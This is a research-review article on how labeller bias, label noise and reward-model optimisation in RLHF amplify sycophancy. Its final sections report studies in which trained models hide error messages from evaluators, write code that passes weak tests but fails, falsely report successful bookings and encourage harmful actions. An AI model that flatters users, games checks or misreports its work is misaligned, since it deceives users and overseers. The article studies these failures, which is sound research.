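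Asking labellers to score accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed labellers an answer to a different question. The labellers rightly called these answers irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Their overall impression of an answer had apparently affected their judgement of its facts.

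### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. To find out whether labellers had encouraged this, the researchers studied 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which agreed better with the user. The researchers then fitted the formula

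P(labeller picks A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight that labellers seem to give that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the gap in scores split into named parts. It predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of a labeller's choice, though labellers also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points. If two answers were otherwise equal, labellers would therefore choose the more agreeable one at most about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. Training can amplify a small bias like this, as the next section explains.

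Even this figure may overstate the bias, because the researchers asked GPT-4 which answer better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If someone asks for a vegetarian recipe, the answer without meat matches their preferences, and labellers are right to choose it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. On average, preferred answers supported the user's view somewhat more than rejected ones, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

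Sharma and colleagues also tested how labellers respond to 266 misconceptions. For each one, they paired a correction that explained the mistake with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Because these labellers had not written the prompts, the test shows how well they resisted a convincing falsehood, not whether people reward answers that agree with their own views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) conjectures that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, as chatbot users do when they press thumbs-up.

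Claude 2's reward model scored answers that agreed with a user's misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. The bare corrections gave no details, so this may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. These were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so a reward model built for Claude 2 was likely to do badly on them. Some of the misconceptions are also debatable, such as "learning music helps boost your thinking".

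The researchers then tested whether optimising for this reward model's scores made answers more sycophantic. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. When they generated more answers, the selected ones were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But they were still more sycophantic than the answers selected when the same reward model was also given a request for truthfulness. During its reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more praise to arguments that users said they liked.

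Sycophancy was already present before training on labellers' comparisons began, so those comparisons can't be the only cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to continue text rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every model with further training did. Further training includes learning from both example answers and comparisons, so this result alone doesn't show which is responsible.

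### Do labellers have stable preferences?

Developers could measure and correct these biases more easily if the preferences behind people's choices were stable. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) investigated whether they are, using a method from psychology. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people chose between faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed reasons for choices they hadn't made, which psychologists call choice blindness.

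In Wu's study, 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After ten of these choices, a new page showed one answer, labelled as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had selected it. On four of these ten pages, the answer was the one they had rejected. Participants missed or didn't mention 91% of the 200 swaps.

| What the participant's explanation referred to | Swaps | Share |
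|---|---|---|
| The mix-up itself | 18 | 9% |
| Details of the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the rejected answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 explanations in the third row are the clearest evidence of choice blindness. In the 69 cases above them, people described the answer they had chosen although it was no longer on the screen, so they must have remembered something about it. Others may have noticed a swap and decided not to object during a paid task. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including some who mentioned them only in a later questionnaire.

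The experiment shows that a reason written after a choice may not be what led to it. This is a problem for datasets that collect written justifications, such as *HelpSteer3-Preference*. It also suggests that asking labellers to confirm their recorded choices would miss many recording errors.

Participants made each choice with both answers in front of them, before any swap, so the result does not show that the original choices were random or wrong. Someone can choose the better answer for a good reason and soon forget which one it was. Labelling platforms don't normally swap answers, so the 91% does not measure how many of their labels are wrong.

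A more direct test, which Wu leaves for future work, would show people the same comparison again later. Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had ten people judge the same GPT-4 answers twice. Those with high scores on a reasoning test repeated 92% of their judgements and the others 45%. The 45% is odd, because someone guessing at random whether each answer was right would repeat about half their judgements, and the sample of ten is too small to show why.

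Other findings also suggest instability. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, about as often as two people would if they each independently picked the more popular answer two-thirds of the time. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked for particular errors gave those errors more weight in their overall ratings. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that people's comparisons of machine translations often didn't produce a consistent ranking. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce their choices.

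### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To measure how much damage wrong labels do, Wu also flipped the labels on some of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. The experiment used two reward models, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one based on Google's Gemma 2 (two billion). The reward margin is the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in a separate test set. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the chosen answer scores higher.

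The margin halved when Wu flipped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern. As in the coat example, random flips narrow the gap between two answers' scores but usually don't change which answer scores higher, and accuracy depends only on that.

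With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model also reversed its preference on 11% of test comparisons. If every gap had only shrunk equally, developers could have made up for it with a smaller β in the optimisation step, but that wouldn't undo reversals. Accuracy fell by just 0.9 points, so about 6% of comparisons must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, which suggests that many of these were probably near-ties.

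Random errors also seemed to strengthen a systematic bias towards longer answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped, perhaps because the flips hid what labellers had liked about the content while the model still gave longer answers higher scores.

Errors on close calls did the most harm. When Wu flipped the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps in score, the margin almost disappeared, and the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test comparisons. When Wu flipped the 30% with the largest gaps, it changed its preference on only 23%. This is worrying because labellers are most likely to make mistakes on close calls. However, Wu flipped all of these close calls, whereas an unsure labeller who guesses gets about half of them right. Guesses add no information, but unlike Wu's flips,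 they don't teach the model the reverse of what people prefer.

### Would AI judges do better?

Replacing people with AI judges would avoid tired or hurried labellers. Wu tested whether AI judges keep track of their own choices by giving fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, 200 comparisons each. After a model chose an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

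Unlike the human participants, the models could reread both answers and their own explanation. When Wu had them first give their choice without an explanation, four models accepted significantly more false statements about that choice. DeepSeek R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly all such statements.

When Wu told the models acting as judges that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. This weakness may have little effect in ordinary labelling, where a program usually asks the judge once and nobody disputes its choice. It could matter more if the conversation being judged includes a user's strong opinion about which answer is right.

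Formatting is a more immediate problem. In the table of chosen and rejected answers, bold text was 26 percentage points more common in the answers GPT-4 Turbo chose than in those it rejected, compared with 3 points for people. This comparison is rough because the choices came from different questions and models. More specific instructions may help. In a dataset where GPT-4 scored answers on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, the difference for bold text was only half a point, although lists were still 7 points more common in preferred answers.

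AI judges replace some human biases with their own, and a single judge applies its biases to every label. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that people and AI judges differ in how they favour long answers. Developers could send an expert the comparisons on which people and AI judges disagree, but this would miss cases where both prefer the same wrong answer because it is longer.

### Bias or disagreement?

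A consistent preference isn't always an error. For example, a labeller may prefer lists because they are easier to read. But a labeller who accepts a false claim because it sounds confident has made a mistake, and would probably choose differently after learning the truth. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that research on sycophancy doesn't test how people perceive the answers, which makes it harder to tell whether a preference for agreeable answers is an error.

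Attempts to remove a bias can also remove a reasonable preference. For example, someone who asks for full instructions may need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections for length bias that more than doubled a reward model's failure rate on prompts where labellers favoured the longer answer.

People also disagree because they want different things. Wu cites *Diverging Preferences* (M. J. Zhang et al., 2025), in which preferences diverged systematically rather than by chance on more than 30% of examples. Suppose 70% of labellers want brief answers and 30% want detailed ones. The Bradley-Terry model scores the brief answer 0.85 higher, as it would if everyone wanted brief answers but chose the wrong one 30% of the time. A model trained on these scores would tend to give brief answers even to people who want detail.

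If 30% of labels favour the more detailed of two answers, some labellers may prefer detail, or all of them may be making random mistakes. Developers can distinguish these cases if they record who gave each label. Over ten such comparisons, people who want detail would choose the detailed answer nearly every time, while random mistakes would lead each labeller to choose it about three times. More labels would help with random mistakes, but if tastes differ, the developer must either decide whose preference to follow or let the model adapt to each user. But labellers who are always swayed by confident wording would also look consistent, so someone still has to check whether the answers they choose are true.

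## How does training turn labellers' bias into model behaviour?

Random labelling errors weaken a preference without reversing it, as in the coat example. To see why, suppose a share P of labellers would choose answer A over answer B, and a mistake then flips each recorded choice with probability ε. The share of recorded choices for A becomes

(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε.

*ROPO* (2024) points out that flipping labels at rate ε changes a preference P by 2ε × |P − ½|, so flips shrink every preference's distance from 50% by the same proportion. As long as ε is below one half, the preferred answer stays the same.

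A consistent bias can make most labellers choose the wrong answer. The effect is easiest to measure in log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), where P is the probability that a labeller chooses one answer over another. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose 60% of labellers would choose the correct answer on its merits, which puts its score 0.41 ahead. If a friendly tone adds 0.6 to the other answer's score, the correct answer falls 0.19 behind and only 45% of labellers choose it.

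Random flips in the labels slow learning. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a limit on how far a trained model can be from the best one. If each label is flipped with probability ε, that limit is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε). The limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so matching the guarantee for clean labels takes 2.8 times as many comparisons when ε is 0.2 and 25 times as many when it is 0.4.

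Their method corrects for the flips by replacing the usual penalty for each comparison with

[(1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded choice − ε × penalty for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε),

which on average equals the penalty without any flips. But a developer who mistakes bias for random error will make things worse. If 70% of labellers pick the $100 answer because it includes working, and the developer assumes that 20% of choices are random flips, the corrected share is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6, or 83%. The wrong answer's lead grows from 0.85 to 1.6.

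Experiments fit this account of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of a reward model's training labels with random ones and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Overall accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 76% with half, 72% with three quarters and 53% with all of them. Accuracy on difficult conversations fell more sharply, from 68% with a quarter of the labels replaced to 55% with three quarters, barely better than guessing.

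Real datasets probably contain both kinds of error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. Some of this supposed noise must follow a pattern. If it were all random flips spread evenly over the data, no method could predict more than 61% of the recorded choices, but Sharma and colleagues' formula with 23 features predicted 71%.

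Errors can also be biased when labellers are independent of one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labellers judge differently under sustained stress. Suppose 40% of rested labellers prefer the warmer of two answers, compared with 70% of stressed ones, and half the labels come from people under stress. Then 55% of all labels favour the warmer answer, even if each person's stress has a separate cause. This is still a hypothesis, as the paper has no data on whether stress affects comparisons this way.

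### Reward models can exaggerate a cue

A reward model doesn't always reproduce labellers' preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to increase that feature, then rewrite the result to reduce it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the effects of rewriting for the effects of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the scores of four reward models.

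The reward models scored the longer version higher 60% of the time, while people preferred it 34% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the majority vote on 39.4% of pairs. The features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and a moderate positive correlation with a reward model's (+0.36).

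This preference was weaker in the models' training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. In ordinary data, such features often accompany better content, so a reward model can learn to treat them as signs of quality. When researchers vary only the feature, people can see that the content hasn't improved, but the model still rewards the feature.

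Reward models didn't exaggerate every bias. They favoured lists about as much as people did, and sycophantic versions slightly less often. AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The human judgements on sycophancy are unreliable, because the three labellers' agreement score was 74%, and three people tossing coins would average 75%.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added the feature to the rejected answer and trained the models on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed.

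| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. The new pairs always mark the answer with the feature as worse, so they lower its score even where the reward model didn't overvalue the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the slightly worse results on sycophancy and lists to this overcorrection. They didn't train a language model on the corrected scores, so the study doesn't show whether doing so would improve the model's answers.

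Reward models also differ in their biases. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model favoured wordy answers to mathematics questions, but some of the best newer ones penalised them.

### How training multiplies a small lead

Even a reward model that copies labellers' preferences exactly can produce a model that is much more biased than they are. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), works out when this happens. Their formula for the optimisation step is

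average score − (distance from the starting model) / β.

The formula in this section divides by β, whereas the earlier one multiplied by it, so a larger β now means stronger optimisation. A β of 10 here is equivalent to 0.1 in the earlier formula.

The best possible model under this formula gives each answer y the probability

starting probability of y × exp(βr) / Z,

where r is the answer's score and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write any other model's result in terms of this one. It equals a constant minus that model's distance from the reweighted model, divided by β, so no model can do better than the reweighted one.

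Suppose a user states a false belief, and 40% of the starting model's answers agree with it while 60% correct it. Every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correcting answer scores 0. At β = 1, agreeing answers get a weight of e, or 2.72, and correcting answers a weight of 1. The share that agree becomes

(0.4 × 2.72) / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1) = 64%.

At β = 3, the weight is 20.1 and the share is 93%. The table also covers a smaller lead and a model that rarely agrees to begin with.

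| Agreeing answers at the start | Their lead in score | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 64% | 93% | over 99% |
| 40% | 0.24 | 46% | 58% | 88% |
| 1% | 1 | 3% | 17% | over 99% |

The lead of 0.24 corresponds to a 56% preference for agreement, the upper limit for labellers in Sharma and colleagues' analysis. At β = 10, that mild preference turns a model that agrees 40% of the time into one that agrees 88% of the time, because training applies the same small advantage repeatedly. A β of 10 is not extreme, since an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* used the equivalent of 50. However, real training may stop well short of the theoretical optimum.

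Shapira and colleagues' general result covers any behaviour, such as agreeing, using lists or sounding confident. Training changes how often it occurs by

Cov(behaviour, exp(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers to a prompt. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the weight exp(βr). In the first example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.72 = 0.41 and Z is 1.69, so the share rises by 0.24, from 40% to 64%.

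The factor 0.4 × 0.6 is largest when a model is undecided. If a model never agrees with a particular false belief, training has no agreeing answers to make more common. A model that agrees only 1% of the time is fairly safe under weak optimisation but not under strong, as the last row of the table shows.

Under the formula, labellers' systematic errors do not affect training if they raise the score of every answer to a prompt equally, because they then have no covariance with anything the model does. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports something similar when automatic checkers replace labellers. Faulty tests for a set of coding problems raised a model's scores in training, but wrongly rewarded answers did not become more common over 800 steps. But models do learn to get round an error when they can, as when one learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected English.

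Amplification can also make a model's answers more alike. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), labellers tend to favour text that already has a high probability under the starting model, even when the answers are equally correct. Suppose this preference adds 0.3 × log(starting probability) to each answer's score. Reweighting then raises the starting probability to the power 1 + 0.3β. With β = 10, the probabilities of two equally good openings to a speech go from 60% and 40% to 84% and 16%.

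### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers without further training, as Sharma and colleagues did. In the example, a correction is selected only if every generated answer is a correction. With four answers, the chance of that is 0.6⁴, or 13%, so the selected answer agrees with the user 87% of the time.

Best-of-four selection picks the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. An agreeing answer that scores 0.01 higher is chosen just as surely as one that scores 1 higher. Random flips shrink the gap without reversing it, so they would weaken the effect of training at a given β but might not weaken best-of-four selection at all.

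In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting answers overlap, so agreement rises less. If an agreeing answer outscores a correcting one 60% of the time, choosing the higher-scoring of two answers raises agreement from 40% to 45%. If agreeing answers always scored higher, it would rise to 64%.

### Why a majority may not be enough

Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic that connects the reward model's scores to labellers' choices. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer to the same prompt, they convert the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds. They then average the log-odds over all pairs, giving more weight to answers the starting model produces more often. If the Bradley-Terry model fits labellers' choices exactly, this average equals the mean score of agreeing answers minus the mean score of correcting answers. Under weak optimisation,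 the sign of that difference determines whether agreement grows or shrinks.

If the fit isn't exact, the statistic has to be large enough to outweigh the error. Suppose all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are wrong by 2 percentage points on average. The guarantee then requires a statistic above 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.22. A 56% preference for agreement gives a statistic of 0.24, just above that threshold.

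A positive statistic isn't the same as a majority for agreement. Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in 90% of the pairs, and 1% of the time in the other 10%, perhaps because the agreeing answers there are absurd.

| Pairs | Agreeing answer wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 10% | 1% | −4.60 |
| Average | 54% | −0.09 |

Agreeing answers win most comparisons but have a lower average score, so a developer who only counted wins would wrongly predict that very weak optimisation increases agreement.

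This case matters little in practice, though. If 40% of answers agree at the start, agreement falls only while β is below about 0.1, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point. At β = 1 it rises to 47%, because training quickly gives almost no weight to the absurd answers and the mildly favoured ones become more common. So the majority was a better guide than the average log-odds at any value of β likely to matter.

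Random errors can reverse the sign of the average too. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the 60% becomes 58% and the 1% becomes 10.8%, which moves the average log-odds from −0.09 to +0.08. Each pair keeps the same winner, but extreme preferences shrink much more than mild ones. Careless labelling therefore does the most damage to strong signals, such as a nearly unanimous rejection of bad answers.

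Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can also outweigh the average. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while nine-tenths of correcting answers score 0 and the rest score 2. Agreement rises from 40% to 53% at β = 1 but falls to 25% at β = 3, because stronger optimisation increasingly favours the few highest-scoring corrections. If the highest scores went to a few very flattering answers, strong optimisation would increase agreement. Testing a model after light training may therefore not reveal what further training will do.

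### Does the tilt predict behaviour?

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which a user expresses doubt or suggests an answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

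On about 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer.

The researchers next used a different language model to generate several answers to each prompt and selected the one that scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

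This supports the step from scores to behaviour, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. More usefully, a tilt measured on one model's answers also predicted how selection would affect another model's answers. The experiment didn't measure labellers' choices, so it can't show that their bias caused the tilt.

The 30–40% figure is also uncertain. The two instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or emotional intensity. In one of their prompt types, the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts count towards the total, some of the tilt is appropriate.

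### Penalising agreement

If developers can't remove the bias from their labels, they can subtract it from the scores. Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected score

r − λA,

where A is 1 if an answer agrees with a false belief and 0 otherwise. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀),

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ is its average over correcting ones. If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example with a lead of 1, λ is 1, and agreement stays at 40% however strong the optimisation. Of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits. But it also keeps the original 40%, because the penalty is designed to stop an increase and not to cure the model.

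The penalty depends on a program that detects agreement, and small gaps in detection matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose the detector catches 80% of agreeing answers and never flags a correction by mistake. With λ = 1, agreement rises from 40% to only 47% at β = 1, but to 76% at β = 3. At β = 3, the detector misses more than four-fifths of the agreeing answers because training has favoured forms of agreement it doesn't detect, such as leaving out facts that would contradict the user.

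The detector must also distinguish users' false beliefs from true ones, or it will penalise a model for agreeing that the Earth orbits the Sun. An imperfect detector can still help. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the scores used to select answers.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a more transparent reward model, which scores answers on named criteria and learns from comparisons how much weight to give each. If labellers' choices give sycophancy a positive weight, developers can see that and change it. They can also require in advance that the weight not be positive. They still need a reliable way to score sycophancy.

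Removing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers trained a small Llama model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the problem.

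An agreement penalty could have a similar side effect, for example if the model learned to correct users in a more confident tone whether or not it was right. Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers wouldn't reveal this, because the trained model writes different answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers a model produces after optimisation. Its survey of 30 published corrections found none with enough evidence to show that the bias had gone rather than moved elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues' penalty still needs the same test, because they derived it mathematically but didn't train a model with it.

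## Do models trained on human approval learn to mislead people?

A labeller could reread an agreeable or wordy answer and notice the fault. But many models now also run commands, search the web and operate other software, and labellers see only part of that work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed RLHF in this situation. They assume that labellers guess what happened out of sight and compare outputs by their expected value, with the same random error as in the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model trained on these choices learns how good the work looks to labellers, which can differ from how good it is.

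In one example, an assistant has to install a driver and then a program that needs it, and the labeller judges the result from a log. The assistant gets 1 point for installing the driver and another 10 for the program, but loses 5 if it tries to install the program and fails. It can also switch off error messages, and it loses 6 points instead of 5 if it hides a failure this way. If the log mentions only the driver, the labeller can't tell whether the assistant stopped there (1 point in total) or hid a failure (−5 points).

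The table shows two versions that Lang and colleagues simulated. The easy installation works half the time, and a labeller who sees only the driver in the log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. The hard installation works 10% of the time, and the labeller puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%.

| What the assistant does | Easy: real value | Easy: apparent value | Hard: real value | Hard: apparent value |
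|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries the program, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the program, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the easy version, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors because that looks best to the human evaluators, even though showing them is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

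In the hard version, the assistant should stop after the driver. But a suspicious labeller would read the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so the assistant scores better by attempting an installation that will probably fail. This is overjustification, where a model accepts a worse outcome to make a better impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

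They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the best-looking behaviour differs from the best behaviour, provided that what happened fully determines what the labeller sees. The work's apparent value minus its real value equals the labeller's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Switching from the best behaviour to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the real value, so this difference grows. Labellers must therefore overestimate the work more, underestimate it less, or both.

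### Modelling what the labeller believed

To address this, Lang and colleagues propose including the labeller's beliefs in the reward model. If a developer knows that the labeller saw a 50% chance of a hidden failure, they can treat the labeller's choice as a judgement of the average of two outcomes, rather than of what really happened. The researchers tried this with a simulated labeller in four cases where ordinary RLHF had picked the wrong action, and their method found the best action in three of them.

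The exception was the easy installation, where the assistant still hid errors. When the program installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the labeller's choices reveal only the average value of those two kinds of success. A reward model could score success with hidden errors extremely highly, score ordinary success correspondingly low, and still predict every choice correctly. More comparisons wouldn't resolve this ambiguity. It also exists in the hard installation, where Lang and colleagues attribute their good result to luck.

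The method also requires developers to know what each labeller believed. Beliefs differ between people, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a computer system. If the labellers' choices leave no ambiguity, small mistakes about beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned values. If ambiguity remains, some reward models that fit the choices perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the problem would. Lang and colleagues mention the simpler option of combining many cheap judgements from labellers who see part of the work with a few expensive ones from labellers who see all of it.

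### What happened to real labellers' judgements

A time limit also prevents labellers from checking all of the work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF under such conditions makes a model better at a task or only better at winning approval.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five labellers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could write tests and run the program. Labellers in both tasks judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned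 more for correct judgements.

The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated labellers in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The test results correlated with labellers' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as labellers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

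| Task and source of reward | Outputs approved | Labellers' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. If we treat it as constant, we can use the table to estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Approving one more wrong output raises both the approval rate and the labellers' error rate, while approving one more right output raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. The increase in approved wrong outputs is therefore half the sum of the changes in the two rates. For programming this is about 14 points, so practically all the extra approval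 went to programs that didn't work. In the first reading case it is about 11 points, more than the total rise in approval, so labellers must also have approved fewer right answers.

Labellers spent as much time on outputs produced after RLHF as on those produced before it, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain these results. A few gullible people didn't cause them either, because error rates rose for 71% to 90% of labellers, depending on the case.

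Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead of approval. Accuracy then improved, and labellers' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This is the study's strongest evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. Rewarding correctness may still make outputs harder to check, since Kirchner and colleagues found that it made mathematical solutions harder to follow.

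The time limits are the main reason for caution. A passage in the reading task averages about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Labellers were already wrong on about 40% of outputs before RLHF. The study also counted "not sure" as a rejection, so doubt about a correct answer was scored as an error, which may help explain why labellers ended up doing worse than chance. The researchers didn't vary the time limit or labellers' expertise, so the size of the effect on careful experts is unknown.

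But the time limits are realistic for much of the feedback developers collect. Wen and colleagues point out that people who vote on public chatbot sites often spend about a minute on each judgement. The last column of the table may therefore describe ordinary feedback fairly well, even if it is a poor guide to an expert's review of a medical or legal answer.

Developers may also struggle to notice the problem by reading a few outputs, because they can make the same mistakes as labellers. An automatic detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. But it did little better than guessing on the programs from this study.

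### Training on users' ratings

Users' thumbs-up ratings are free to collect, but users often see even less of a model's work than paid labellers do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, other language models supplied positive or negative ratings, and the researchers trained the model on the results.

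They used four settings: conversations about personal problems, help with bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions. The booking setting resembles Lang and colleagues' installation because the user can't see that the booking tool has failed. The researchers measured how often the model encouraged harmful behaviour, falsely reported a successful booking, increased the chance that a user took a harmful action, or agreed with an extreme opinion. These behaviours became more common within a few rounds, even though the model had been through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start.

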